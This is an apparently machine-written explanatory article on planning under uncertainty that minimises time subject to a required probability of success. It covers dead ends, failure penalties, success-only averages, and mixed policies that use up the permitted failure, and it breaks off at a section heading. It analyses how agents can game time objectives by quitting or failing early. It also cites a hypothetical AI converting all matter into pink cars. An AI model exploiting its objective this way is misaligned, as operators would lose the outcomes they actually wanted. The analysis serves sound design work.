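# Reaching a goal as fast as possible with a required probability of success

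## The problem and its terms

Reaching a goal as fast as possible with a required probability of success is a problem in planning under uncertainty. An agent, which may be a robot, a vehicle or a computer program, is given a goal and a required probability, such as 0.95. It must find the plan that takes the least time or the fewest actions while reaching the goal with at least that probability. Faster plans are often less likely to succeed. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) describes a fleet of drones sent to contain a wildfire. Each drone flies through turbulent wind and among moving obstacles, and a collision destroys it. The operator cares how soon the drones arrive and how many of them crash on the way.

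The *success floor*, written p, is the lowest probability of reaching the goal that the task allows. The *permitted failure* is 1 − p. A *run* is one attempt, which ends when it reaches the goal, fails or stops. With a floor of 0.95, an average of up to one run in twenty may fail. The floor sets the minimum success rate over many runs, or the minimum chance of success before a single run begins, but it does not guarantee how a particular run will end.

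### States, actions and policies

The usual model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, which Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, trace to work by Bellman and Shapley in the 1950s. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and known probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The real probabilities may differ from the model's, so an agent that meets a required success probability of 0.95 in the model may not meet it in reality.

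*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives an everyday example in which an employee has to get from home to work. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving time depends on the traffic, which may be light, medium or heavy. The train takes 35 minutes but may be delayed, in which case the employee can wait or go back home for the car or the bicycle. The states include being at home and standing on the platform with the train delayed. The actions include cycling and waiting, and the probabilities include the chance of heavy traffic.

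A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Some policies depend only on the present state. Others also depend on what has happened so far, such as how many minutes have passed or how often the train has been late. A policy may also involve random choices. In a *mixture*, for example, the agent draws one policy at random from several before the run starts and follows it to the end.

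A run succeeds when it enters a *goal* state, where it ends. The *time to goal* is the number of steps the run takes or, if actions differ in length, the sum of their durations. Most papers use *cost* instead of time, because the same mathematics applies to fuel and money. If every action costs 1, the total cost is the number of steps. Randour and colleagues assign infinite cost to a run that never reaches the goal. This convention is natural, since such a run has no arrival time, but it causes most of the trouble described below.

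A *dead end* is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Let $P^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that policy π reaches the goal from state s, and let $P^{*}(s)$ be the largest such probability over all policies. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines s as a dead end if $P^{*}(s) = 0$.

A state is a dead end only if no policy can reach the goal from it. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, distinguishes dead ends from states that are hopeless only under a particular policy. A robot with a broken axle is in a dead end, but one that circles a pillar forever could still reach the goal under a better policy. Both runs count as failures when checking whether a policy meets the required probability of success. A planner usually doesn't know in advance which states are dead ends, but it can find them by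 ignoring time and computing $P^{*}$, the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state.

### The problem in symbols

With $s_0$ as the starting state, the problem reads:

$$
\min_{\pi}\ \text{time}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\pi}(s_0) \ \geq\ p .
$$

Otsubo equivalently requires the probability of never reaching the goal to be at most ε, where ε = 1 − p. Requirements that cap the probability of an unwanted event are called *chance constraints*.

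If p is higher than $P^{*}(s_0)$, no policy qualifies. If p equals $P^{*}(s_0)$, only the safest policies qualify, and the best of these is the fastest. If the designer lowers p further, every policy that already qualified still does, and faster but riskier policies may qualify too. The best attainable time therefore either falls or stays the same.

The formula does not define time(π). When some runs fail, there are several reasonable ways to combine the times of many runs into a single number, and they do not all favour the same policy.

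### From the stochastic shortest path problem to a success floor

The problem grew out of an older one that made no allowance for failure. The ordinary shortest path problem asks for the shortest route through a network in which every move has a certain outcome. In the *stochastic shortest path problem*, the outcomes are uncertain, and the agent wants to reach a goal state at the lowest expected cost. According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Eaton and Zadeh first formulated it in 1962 as a pursuit problem, in which a pursuer wants to intercept a target in the least expected time while the target moves at random among a finite number of positions. Eaton and Zadeh turned the moving target into a fixed one by treating the positions of the pursuer and target together as a single state. The goal is then any state in which the two positions coincide.

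Later authors called the same problem either the first passage problem or transient programming. In their 1991 analysis, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added a fourth name, the stochastic shortest path problem, which became the standard one.

Eaton and Zadeh also introduced the idea of a *proper* policy, which underlies the classical theory. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability one from every starting state, and improper otherwise. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state. The second assumption holds automatically when each step takes time, because a run that never reaches the goal takes infinitely many steps. Under these conditions, they prove that some proper policy is optimal and depends only on the current state.

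So minimising expected time in the classical problem implicitly requires a success probability of 1. A policy with any chance of wandering forever has an infinite expected time, which makes it worse than any policy that is sure to arrive. In the commuting example, the employee always gets to work eventually, the expected times are finite, and driving has the lowest, at 33 minutes.

Dead ends break this arrangement. Suppose that every policy has at least some small probability q of entering one. The expected time is then

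$$
(1-q)\times(\text{average time of the successful runs}) \;+\; q\times\infty \;=\; \infty ,
$$

whatever q is. A policy that fails once in a million runs gets the same score as one that fails every second time. *Expected time* no longer ranks anything. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) contains about the smallest case possible. One action reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and another with probability 3/4, and a failure of either leads to a state with no way out. Anyone would pick the second action, but the expected time to the goal is infinite for both.

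Dead ends also cause problems in practice. Kolobov and colleagues point out that value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates an estimate of the cost remaining from each state, does not converge when there are dead ends, because the estimates for dead ends grow without bound. Agents that learn by trial and error have similar difficulty. De Mari Pereira and de Barros (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, warn that standard reinforcement learning may diverge if it gives future costs their full weight, and that discounting them can make the agent worse at reaching the goal.

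When dead ends exist but some policy avoids them all, the expected-time criterion still gives an answer. But every policy that risks reaching a dead end has infinite expected time, so the agent will take any detour, however long, to avoid even a slight risk. A designer who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure to halve the travel time cannot express that preference with this criterion.

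One repair is to rank success strictly above speed. Kolobov and colleagues do this for cases in which no finite penalty for failure would be acceptable, such as an ascent of Mount Everest. They first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then minimise cost among the policies that achieve that maximum. This restores a ranking but still allows no loss in the probability of success for a gain in speed, and Otsubo objects that the resulting policies may be too conservative. For milder cases, Kolobov and colleagues assign failure a finite penalty. Their example is a traveller to a concert in another city who takes a cheap flight with a risky connection because missing the concert would cost only the ticket. A finite penalty allows a trade between speed and success, but the designer has to guess which penalty will produce a tolerable failure rate, and Otsubo notes that the relation between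 the two is unclear.

With a success floor, the designer specifies the tolerable rate directly, which removes the guesswork. Roche and colleagues report that Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet studied the requirement alone in 2016. Their method determines whether any policy meets a given threshold and stops as soon as it finds one. Otsubo and, later, Roche and colleagues each instead minimise a cost over all the policies that meet the floor.

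### Why a floor needs a second objective

Some designers instead set a floor to limit the agent's ambition. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on AI alignment, describes an AI whose goal is that at least one car be painted pink. If it maximises the probability of that outcome, it may convert all the matter within its reach into pink cars, since each additional car makes it slightly more certain that at least one exists. With a floor of 0.95, an ordinary paint job would be enough, but the AI could still convert everything, because a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99999999 also meets the floor. Something else has to determine which of the acceptable plans the agent carries out. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, regard this freedom as useful, since a designer can add further criteria that favour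 cautious behaviour. Time and step count are obvious candidates for the second objective. They can be measured with a clock or a counter, without judging the worth of what the agent did, and minimising them favours plans that end early over plans like repainting the whole world, though this does not establish that a fast agent is safe.

Maximising the probability of success is also not enough on its own. Another small example in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* has one action that reaches the goal in a single step and a second that reaches it through a chain of k intermediate states. Both succeed with certainty, so a criterion based only on the probability of success does not distinguish between them, even if k is a million. Minimising steps selects the first action, which takes 1 step instead of k + 1.

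### An example with two routes

In these last cases, going faster does not make success less likely. In harder cases it does, and *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can trade reliability for speed gradually. In each round the robot takes either a slow step, which it survives with probability 0.95, or a fast step, which covers twice the distance but which it survives with probability 0.7. The last step carries no risk, because the robot has then arrived. For a goal ten units away, the paper's formulas give nine rounds and a success probability of about 0.66 if the robot takes a single fast step at the end. If it takes only fast steps, it needs five rounds and succeeds with probability 0.24. Between these extremes, each additional fast step saves one round and multiplies the probability of success by about 0.78.

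A coarser case is easier to reason about. An agent stands at a fork with two routes to its goal:

| Route | Steps | Probability of success | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 20 | 1 | it never fails |
| Shortcut | 5 | 0.8 | dead end at step 5 |

The success floor is 0.95, so the probability of failure can be at most 0.05. The shortcut ends at step 5 whether it succeeds or fails, so its failed runs are as short as its successful ones. This matters a good deal when an average includes failed runs.

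If the agent had to take the same route on every run, it would have to take the safe one, because the shortcut's success probability of 0.8 is below the floor. It would also take the safe route under the classical theory, in which any chance of never arriving makes the expected time infinite. The safe route takes 20 steps and always succeeds, but the floor requires success in only 95% of runs. The agent could therefore use a mixture, choosing at random at the fork so that a few of its runs take the shortcut. The question is whether an agent that must be as fast as the floor allows will use such a mixture and, if so, how many of its runs it will send down the shortcut.

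## How time is counted when an attempt can fail

Whether the agent at the fork should ever take the shortcut depends on how a failed run counts towards its time. Plain expected time rules out the shortcut, even as part of a mixture, because the clock keeps running after a run fails, so any chance of never arriving makes the expected time infinite. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, gives an example in which one policy reaches the goal in 95% of runs. If waiting in the dead end has no cost, that policy has an expected cost of 1.1. If every step spent in the dead end has a cost of 1, every policy has an infinite expected cost, although its probability of reaching the goal is unchanged. A usable measure has to stop the clock at failure, leave out the failed runs, or replace the average with a time limit.

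### Four measures of time

Let N be the number of steps a run takes until it ends, at the goal or in failure, and let P be the probability that policy π reaches the goal from the start.

*All-runs time* is the average length of all runs, with the clock stopped when a run fails:

$$
T_{\text{all}}(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[N] \;=\; P\,S + (1-P)\,F ,
$$

where S is the average length of the successful runs and F that of the failed ones. For the shortcut this is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 steps. The definition needs a rule for when a run has failed. Otsubo stops the clock as soon as the agent has no chance of reaching the goal under the policy it is following, even if a different policy could still get there.

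A *failure penalty* adds a fixed number of steps, D, for each failed run:

$$
T_{D}(\pi) \;=\; T_{\text{all}}(\pi) + (1-P)\,D .
$$

The shortcut then scores 5 + 0.2D, which is 7 steps if D is 10 and 25 steps if D is 100.

*Success-only time* is the average over the runs that reach the goal:

$$
T_{\text{succ}}(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[N \mid \text{goal reached}] \;=\; S .
$$

The average over successful runs alone is also 5 for the shortcut, because its failed runs happen to last exactly as long as its successful ones. The two measures usually differ. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, nine runs in ten reach the goal at a cost of 1. The remaining tenth cost 2 each, and half of those reach the goal while the other half end in the dead end. The success-only cost is therefore (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95, or about 1.05. This is below the all-runs cost of 1.1 because failures cost more than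 the average success.

Dividing by the probability of success, here 0.95, keeps failed runs from lowering the average time. *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (Piribauer and Baier, 2019) also studies an average that counts each failed run as zero and omits this division. That average suits a reward collected only on arrival, since failing forfeits the reward. When the average measures time, however, lower is better, so failing improves the score. The shortcut would score 0.8 × 5 = 4, and a policy that failed on every run would score zero, the best possible score.

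The *deadline criterion* is the shortest time limit within which the agent reaches the goal with probability at least p:

$$
T_{\text{dl}}(\pi) \;=\; \min\{\, n : P^{\pi}_{n}(s_0) \ge p \,\} .
$$

Here $P^{\pi}_{n}(s_0)$ is the probability of reaching the goal in at most n steps, which Teichteil-Königsbuch computes one step at a time. With p = 0.95, the safe route scores 20. The shortcut has no finite score because its probability of success never rises above 0.8, however many steps are allowed. The same is true of any policy that never reaches the required probability of success, so the requirement is built into the measure.

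| Measure | Safe route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expected time | 20 | infinite |
| All-runs time | 20 | 5 |
| All-runs time, failure penalty of 10 | 20 | 7 |
| All-runs time, failure penalty of 100 | 20 | 25 |
| Success-only time | 20 | 5 |
| Deadline criterion, p = 0.95 | 20 | infinite |
| Deadline criterion, p = 0.8 | 20 | 5 |

### How early failure lowers the average

The all-runs average includes the length of failed runs, so if failures come sooner than successes, turning a success into a failure lowers the average. Let S be the average length of a successful run and F that of a failed run. If a share q of all runs changes from success to failure while S and F stay the same, the average falls by q(S − F). An agent that minimises all-runs time can therefore lower its average by failing more often, even when the risk makes none of its successful runs faster.

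Roche and colleagues construct a case in which the risky route is worse in every respect an operator would care about. Each action costs 5. The certain route takes four actions and so costs 20. The risky route takes five, for a total of 25, and its first action leads to a dead end with probability 0.6. A run that fails there has cost only 5, to which the planner adds a failure penalty of 10. The average for the risky route is

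$$
0.4\times 25 \;+\; 0.6\times(5+10) \;=\; 10 + 9 \;=\; 19 .
$$

The agent takes the risky route because its average time, including the penalty, is 19, which is less than the certain route's 20. It does so even though the risky route fails more often than it succeeds and is slower when it does succeed. Without the penalty, the average would be 13. The penalty would have to exceed about 11.7 for the agent to choose the certain route. Under success-only time, the risky route takes 25 and the certain route takes 20, so the agent chooses the certain route without any penalty.

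If the probability of success must be at least 0.7, the risky route alone no longer qualifies, but the agent can still take it in some runs. If it takes the risky route with probability α, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6α, so α can be as high as 0.5. At α = 0.5, the average time is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 19 = 19.5, which is still below the certain route's 20.

| Policy | Probability of success | All-runs cost | All-runs cost, penalty of 10 | Success-only cost |
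|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain route | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Risky route | 0.4 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Even mixture | 0.7 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 21.4 |

The agent now fails in 30% of its runs to save an average of half a unit of time, and its successful runs take longer on average than if it had always taken the certain route. Raising the required probability of success to 0.95 would shrink the effect, because the agent could take the risky route in only one run in twelve and would save about 0.08 units on average. Roche and colleagues argue that a limit on failure reduces the bias but cannot remove it while the objective still rewards failure.

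The bias arises only if the agent may choose between different probabilities of success. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) counts the cost of failed runs but compares only policies with the highest possible probability of success. Under this criterion, an agent cannot improve its score by failing more often. It can still prefer policies whose unavoidable failures come early, which is a real saving because those runs would fail anyway.

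### Quitting at once

The cheapest failure of all is not to start. Remove the shortcut from the fork, so that the agent has only the safe route, which takes 20 steps and never fails. Suppose that the agent may quit at any time and that failure carries no penalty. With a floor of 0.95, it can quit before its first step in 5% of runs, and its all-runs time becomes

$$
0.95\times 20 \;+\; 0.05\times 0 \;=\; 19 .
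$$

The agent saves one step on average, but none of its runs reaches the goal sooner. The saving grows with the length of the task. If the safe route took 1,000 steps, quitting in 5% of runs would save 50 steps on average.

Removing the quit action does not necessarily close this loophole, because under Otsubo's rule the clock stops once the agent's own policy leaves it no chance of reaching the goal. An agent that commits to pacing back and forth forever therefore fails almost immediately, and its run adds about one step to the total. The all-runs time would be 19.05 instead of 19.

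A failure penalty of D steps changes the saving to 0.05 × (20 − D). Quitting still saves time if D is 10, but it adds time once D exceeds 20. For a 1,000-step route, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 steps, so a single penalty for tasks of very different lengths may remove the incentive to quit short tasks but not long ones. In Roche and colleagues' example, an agent that could quit at the start for the 10-step penalty would no longer need the risky route. With a success floor of 0.7, it could take the certain route in 70% of runs and quit in the rest, averaging 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 steps, including the penalty.

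Here, success-only time is 20 steps whether the agent sets out every time or quits at the start 5% of the time. The deadline criterion at p = 0.95 is also 20 steps for both policies. Since the policies tie, the designer needs a further rule, such as preferring the higher probability of success, to rule out the pointless failures.

### Choosing the failure penalty

Kolobov and colleagues worked out the finite-penalty model in detail and found that the obvious version of it misbehaves. In that version the agent pays D when it enters a dead end, and the run stops. Consider a state with a single action that costs ε(D + 1), where ε is a small probability. The action reaches the goal with probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from this state is

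$$
\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D \;=\; D + \varepsilon ,
$$

which is more than the cost of being in a dead end, even though the goal is still within reach. A larger D does not help, because the excess is ε whatever D is.

They therefore let the agent give up anywhere at a price of D. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) the cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) the probability that it leads to state s′, then

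$$
J(s) \;=\; \min\Big\{ D,\ \min_{a}\Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J(s') \Big] \Big\} .
$$

Letting the agent give up at any time for a penalty of D is the same as adding to every state an action that leads straight to the goal and carries that penalty. The agent can then reach the goal with certainty from every state, so the problem becomes an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which standard methods can solve. However, a designer who also requires a minimum probability of success has to count runs that use the extra action as failures. Otherwise the agent could meet any requirement by giving up at the start.

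The size of D indirectly determines how often the agent fails. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while the second costs 3 and always reaches it. If D is 4, the first action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second, so the two actions are rated equally even though the first fails half the time.

At the fork, the shortcut's score of 5 + 0.2D equals the safe route's score of 20 when the penalty D is 75. Without a floor, the agent always takes the shortcut if the penalty is smaller, succeeding in 80% of runs, and always takes the safe route if it is larger. At 75, every mixture of the two routes has the same score. No value of D makes a policy that succeeds 95% of the time the only best one, so a designer who wants that rate cannot replace the floor with a penalty.

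Kolobov and colleagues prove that when the penalty is above some threshold, the finite-penalty model has the same optimal policies as a model that puts success strictly first. They know of no principled way to choose a penalty above this threshold, but they think a large enough one is usually easy to guess. In their experiments on two sets of planning benchmarks, a penalty of 500 was enough for every problem.

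When a penalty is combined with a floor on the probability of success, the floor may have no effect if the penalty is large. Roche and colleagues tested the combination on Triangle Tireworld, a benchmark in which a car crosses a triangular grid and may get a flat tyre after any move. Spare tyres are available all along the border, but that route is longer. In one version, with 25 rows and some extra spares in the interior, the car always reached the goal when the penalty was 100, whatever the floor. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded in about 94% of runs even when the floor was only 0.15. The success rate followed the floor only when the penalty was 5 or 20.

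When the required probability of success was 0.02, the planner with a penalty and Roche and colleagues' planner, which minimises cost over successful runs only, both reached the goal in 2% of runs. Successful runs cost 39.8 on average with the penalty planner and 28.4 with theirs. Roche and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in objectives. Some of it may also arise because their planner's policy could adapt to the cost already incurred and the penalty planner's could not.

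### Which measure fits which task

All-runs time fits tasks in which a minute of operation costs the same in fuel, wear or shared machine time whether or not the run succeeds. Multiplying it by the number of runs gives a fleet's total operating time. Researchers disagree about whether to count failed runs. Teichteil-Königsbuch objected in 2012 that they enter the average "uselessly (and regrettably)", but five years later co-wrote a paper with Trevizan and colleagues in which they include failed runs and call the result perhaps even more natural. The right choice depends on whether a failed run uses up anything the operator has to pay for.

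Low operating time is not a sufficient aim, since a vehicle that never leaves the depot has no operating time but never succeeds. If the agent can try again after a failure, as when a robot arm discards a spoiled part and picks up the next one, a better measure is the operating time per success, $T_{\text{all}}/P$. Quitting at the start of 5% of runs may lower the average operating time from 20 to 19, but the time per success is still 19 / 0.95 = 20. In Roche and colleagues' example, the risky route takes 13 / 0.4 = 32.5 per success even without a penalty, compared with 20 for the certain route. This measure is not useful for a task that can be attempted only once.

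A failure penalty is appropriate if the operator can express the loss from a failure as an amount of time. If a warehouse robot gets stuck and staff need ten minutes to free it, the penalty is ten minutes. The traveller to the concert can also measure the loss from failure, which is the price of the ticket, and may sensibly stay at home if getting there would cost more than the concert is worth.

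Success-only time fits tasks in which a failed run contributes nothing and its length doesn't matter. Roche and colleagues use it for their firefighting drones because a drone that crashes after ten seconds has done nothing to put out the fire. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a computer program that may never halt. One can still ask how long the program runs when it does halt.

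This measure also creates a perverse incentive to abandon slow runs. Suppose that delays on the safe route stretch 5% of runs from 20 steps to 100. If the agent completes every run, it averages 24 steps. If it gives up whenever it meets a delay, its success-only average falls to 20, and it still succeeds in 95% of runs. A late arrival raises the average only if it is slower than the average of the other successful runs. For this reason, Baier and colleagues find that the best decision in one branch can depend on the rewards in another branch that the run can no longer enter.

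Minimising success-only time also gives the agent no reason to succeed often. Piribauer and Baier warn that a policy chosen to maximise a reward averaged over successful runs may reach the goal with only a very small probability, and the same can happen when the agent minimises time. A third route at the fork that reached the goal in 4 steps, but only once in a thousand runs, would have a better success-only time than the shortcut or the safe route, and only the success floor would exclude it.

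The deadline criterion fits tasks in which arriving late is as bad as not arriving. For example, it gives a traveller who wants to be 95% sure of hearing a concert the time needed for the journey. It ignores how far ahead of the deadline a run arrives. A policy that reached the goal in 5 steps in 90% of runs and in 20 steps in the rest would score 20 at p = 0.95, the same as the safe route, although most of its runs would be four times as fast. The criterion also ignores whether the worst 5% of runs arrive one step late or never. A courier with many parcels to deliver would care about both, and would need an average as well as a deadline.

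## Why the fastest acceptable policy uses up the permitted failure

The safe route at the fork never fails, so an agent with a success floor of 0.95 could exceed the floor by five percentage points by always taking it. If the agent minimises all-runs time or success-only time, it instead takes the shortcut in a quarter of its runs, which lowers its success probability to exactly 0.95. The reason is largely general rather than specific to this fork.

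### The mixing argument

Let A be a policy that succeeds more often than the floor requires, and let B be a faster policy that succeeds too rarely. If P is the probability of success and T the all-runs time, then $P_A > p > P_B$ and $T_A > T_B$. In a mixture that draws B with probability α and A otherwise, success and time are plain averages of the two policies:

$$
P = (1-\alpha)P_A + \alpha P_B , \qquad T = (1-\alpha)T_A + \alpha T_B .
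$$

As α rises from zero, the average time starts to fall immediately. The probability of success falls too, but it stays above p for a while because A had some to spare. The agent can raise α until the two meet, at

$$
\alpha^{*} = \frac{P_A - p}{P_A - P_B} .
$$

This mixture meets the floor and takes $\alpha^{*}(T_A - T_B)$ less time than A, so A is not the fastest acceptable policy. If B itself meets the floor, then B is already acceptable and faster than A. A policy that succeeds with probability above p can therefore be optimal only if no policy, acceptable or not, is faster. Otherwise the optimal policy succeeds with probability exactly p.

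B only has to be faster than A. B may be far more dangerous, but then the agent uses it less often and may save very little time.

At the fork, $\alpha^{*}$ = (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25. Out of 1,000 runs, 750 take the safe route and arrive after 20 steps. The other 250 take the shortcut, where 200 arrive after 5 steps and 50 hit the dead end. The total is 16,250 steps, or 16.25 per run.

| Share of runs on the shortcut | Probability of success | All-runs time | Success-only time |
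|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 18.5 | 18.78 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 16.25 | 16.84 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 12.5 | 13.33 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver who may fail on at most 1% of trips. One path has a cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure, while the other has a cost of 10 and a 1.5% chance of failure. A driver who must always take the same path has to take the first. If the driver instead chooses the path by tossing a fair coin before each trip, the average cost falls to 15 and the failure rate rises to exactly the permitted 1%.

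An agent with one floor never needs to mix more than two policies. On a chart of success against time, each policy is a point, and mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them. The fastest mixture for any given probability of success lies on one of these lines, so adding more policies can't make the agent faster. Ono and colleagues prove that K constraints need at most K + 1 policies, so an agent that also had to respect a fuel limit might need three. For constraints on long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound by counting only the independent constraints that bind at the optimum.

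### The same argument for success-only time

Success-only time needs a separate check, because it is a ratio and a mixture's ratio is not the plain average of its parts. A policy that rarely succeeds contributes few successful runs, so it has little influence on their average. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the success-only times of the two policies, the mixture has

$$
S = \frac{(1-\alpha)P_A\,S_A + \alpha P_B\,S_B}{(1-\alpha)P_A + \alpha P_B} .
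$$

This is still an average of $S_A$ and $S_B$, but each is weighted by its policy's share of the successful runs. If B has the lower success-only time and sometimes succeeds, S equals $S_A$ when α is zero and falls as α increases. The agent therefore raises α until its success probability drops to the floor, as before.

At the fork, the shortcut accounts for 25% of all runs but only 200 of the 950 successful ones, or about 21%. The success-only time is (750 × 20 + 200 × 5) / 950, which is about 16.84 steps. This is longer than the all-runs time of 16.25 steps because it leaves out the 50 short runs that failed. In their Tireworld tests, Roche and colleagues minimised success-only time and obtained success rates close to the floor at every setting.

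Leaving failed runs out of the average therefore removes the reward for failing early, but the agent still uses up the permitted failure because the extra failures come with faster successes.

### The price of reliability

A planner can reach the same optimum by putting a price on success. Suppose it credits each policy with λ steps for success, in proportion to how often the policy succeeds, and picks the policy with the lowest value of

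$$
T(\pi) - \lambda P(\pi) .
$$

The number λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, interpret it as a reward for staying safe. At the fork, the safe route scores 20 − λ and the shortcut scores 5 − 0.8λ. Lower scores are better, so the shortcut is preferred when λ is below 75 and the safe route when it is above 75. An optimal policy can mix the two routes only if their scores tie, so λ must be 75.

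A 75-step reward for success ranks policies in the same way as a 75-step penalty for failure, which is why the two routes also tied at a failure penalty of 75. The size of the reward or penalty determines which policies to mix, and the required probability of success determines how much of each to use.

A rate of 75 steps per unit of probability is 0.75 steps per percentage point. Raising the floor from 0.95 to 0.96 therefore increases the all-runs time from 16.25 to 17 steps, and lowering it to 0.94 reduces the time to 15.5.

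When the agent has several risks to choose from, it first takes the one that saves the most steps per percentage point of success given up. If it may quit at the start without penalty, quitting saves 20 steps and gives up 100 percentage points of success, or 0.2 steps per point. The shortcut saves 0.75 steps per point. With a floor of 0.95, the agent therefore uses all the permitted failure on the shortcut and averages 16.25 steps, compared with 19 if it only quits. It starts quitting only if the floor is below 0.8, when it already takes the shortcut in every remaining run and has no better way to save time.

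More generally, Schmid and colleagues show that mixtures make the curve of lowest cost against required safety convex. For all-runs time, this means that each further point of success costs at least as much time as the one before. Success-only time can behave differently. At the fork its lowest value for a floor between 0.8 and 1 is

$$
S(p) = 80 - \frac{60}{p} ,
$$

so the first point of success that the agent gives up saves about 0.6 steps, and the last one before it reaches 0.8 saves about 0.93. A designer who lowers the floor gets slightly more speed for each further point.

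The agent accepts more risk, up to the permitted limit, for any reduction in expected distance or time, however small. Ono and colleagues planned a landing on real Martian terrain with a permitted failure probability of 0.1%, minimizing the expected distance that a rover would have to drive from its landing point to two science targets. The best single plan had an expected distance of 645.49 and a 0.016% probability of failure. A second plan had an expected distance of 641.02 and a 0.574% probability of failure. The optimal mixture uses the second plan 15.1% of the time, which brings the probability of failure to exactly 0.1% and the expected distance to about 644.8. Compared with the best single plan, the mixture shortens the expected drive by about 0.1% and makes losing the mission about six times as likely. An operator who saw both figures would probably require a higher probability of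 success.

### When some of the permitted failure goes unused

Ono and colleagues prove that at the optimum either the multiplier is zero or the agent fails as often as it is permitted to. A multiplier of zero means that giving up more success would save no time. This happens at the fork if the floor is 0.75. The agent takes the shortcut on every run, because mixing in the safe route would only slow it down, and it succeeds in 80% of runs, five percentage points more than required. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) finds the same division in a different problem, where the best unconstrained policy is optimal if it respects the limit, and otherwise a mixture of two policies is optimal.

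Whether the fastest policy meets the floor depends on how time is counted. If quitting carries no penalty and the agent minimises all-runs time, the fastest policy is to quit at once, which never succeeds, so every floor above zero binds. But if the penalty for failure is above 75 steps, the safe route scores better and the agent uses none of the permitted failure.

The allowance may also go unused if the agent cannot choose at random. At the fork, such an agent would have only the safe route. Ono and colleagues give a larger example, in which a vehicle crosses a map with obstacles and may hit one in at most 2% of runs. The best single policy within this limit has an expected path length of 130.8 and a collision probability of only 0.64%. A much shorter path, at 98.7, has a collision probability of 2.28%, slightly over the limit. When the vehicle may choose at random, it takes the shorter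 path in 83% of runs, which cuts the average length to 104.2 and raises the collision probability to exactly 2%.

Such large gaps are not typical. In 200 problems with randomly placed obstacles, Ono and colleagues found that mixing improved the result in only 37, often by very little. A vehicle that steers freely can usually pass a little closer to an obstacle until its collision risk reaches the limit, so it can use up the permitted failure without choosing at random. Forbidding random choice therefore does little to prevent this when the agent has many slightly different policies to choose from. An agent whose choices may depend on what it observes can also replace a random choice with something that varies by itself, such as whether the first traffic light is red.

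Ono and colleagues defend choosing a landing site by lot with the example of an operator who has 1,000 landers, of which 999 must land safely. The operator could simply send 849 to one site and 151 to the other. For a single lander, they concede that whether the draw meets the limit depends on the observer. The probability of failure is 0.1% before the draw, but for anyone who knows that the draw picked the riskier site, it is 0.574%, which breaks the limit.

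A designer can rule this out by requiring the agent to meet the floor again at every later point in the run. At the fork, an agent whose coin has selected the shortcut has only a 0.8 chance of success, so it may not take that route. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that random choice gives no advantage under this rule. Every policy in the mixture must be acceptable by itself, and the best of several acceptable policies is at least as good as their average. However, the stricter rule may also force an agent to reject a good plan because its chance of success dips below the floor after bad luck.

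Some planners leave part of the allowance unused because they overestimate the risk. Otsubo simulated a robot that had to pass two obstacles and could collide in at most 5% of runs. The planned policy collided in 3,014 of 100,000 runs, or about 3%, and had a success-only cost of 16.1. The safest policies collided only 9 to 12 times, but their success-only cost was 19.3. To make the problem easier to solve, Otsubo replaced the failure probability with an upper estimate that adds about 0.1 percentage points for each step before arrival. If a successful run lasts about 16 steps, this adds about 1.6 points, which limits the true failure rate to roughly 3.5%. The coarse planning grid may explain why the observed rate was lower still.

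### Why the deadline criterion behaves differently

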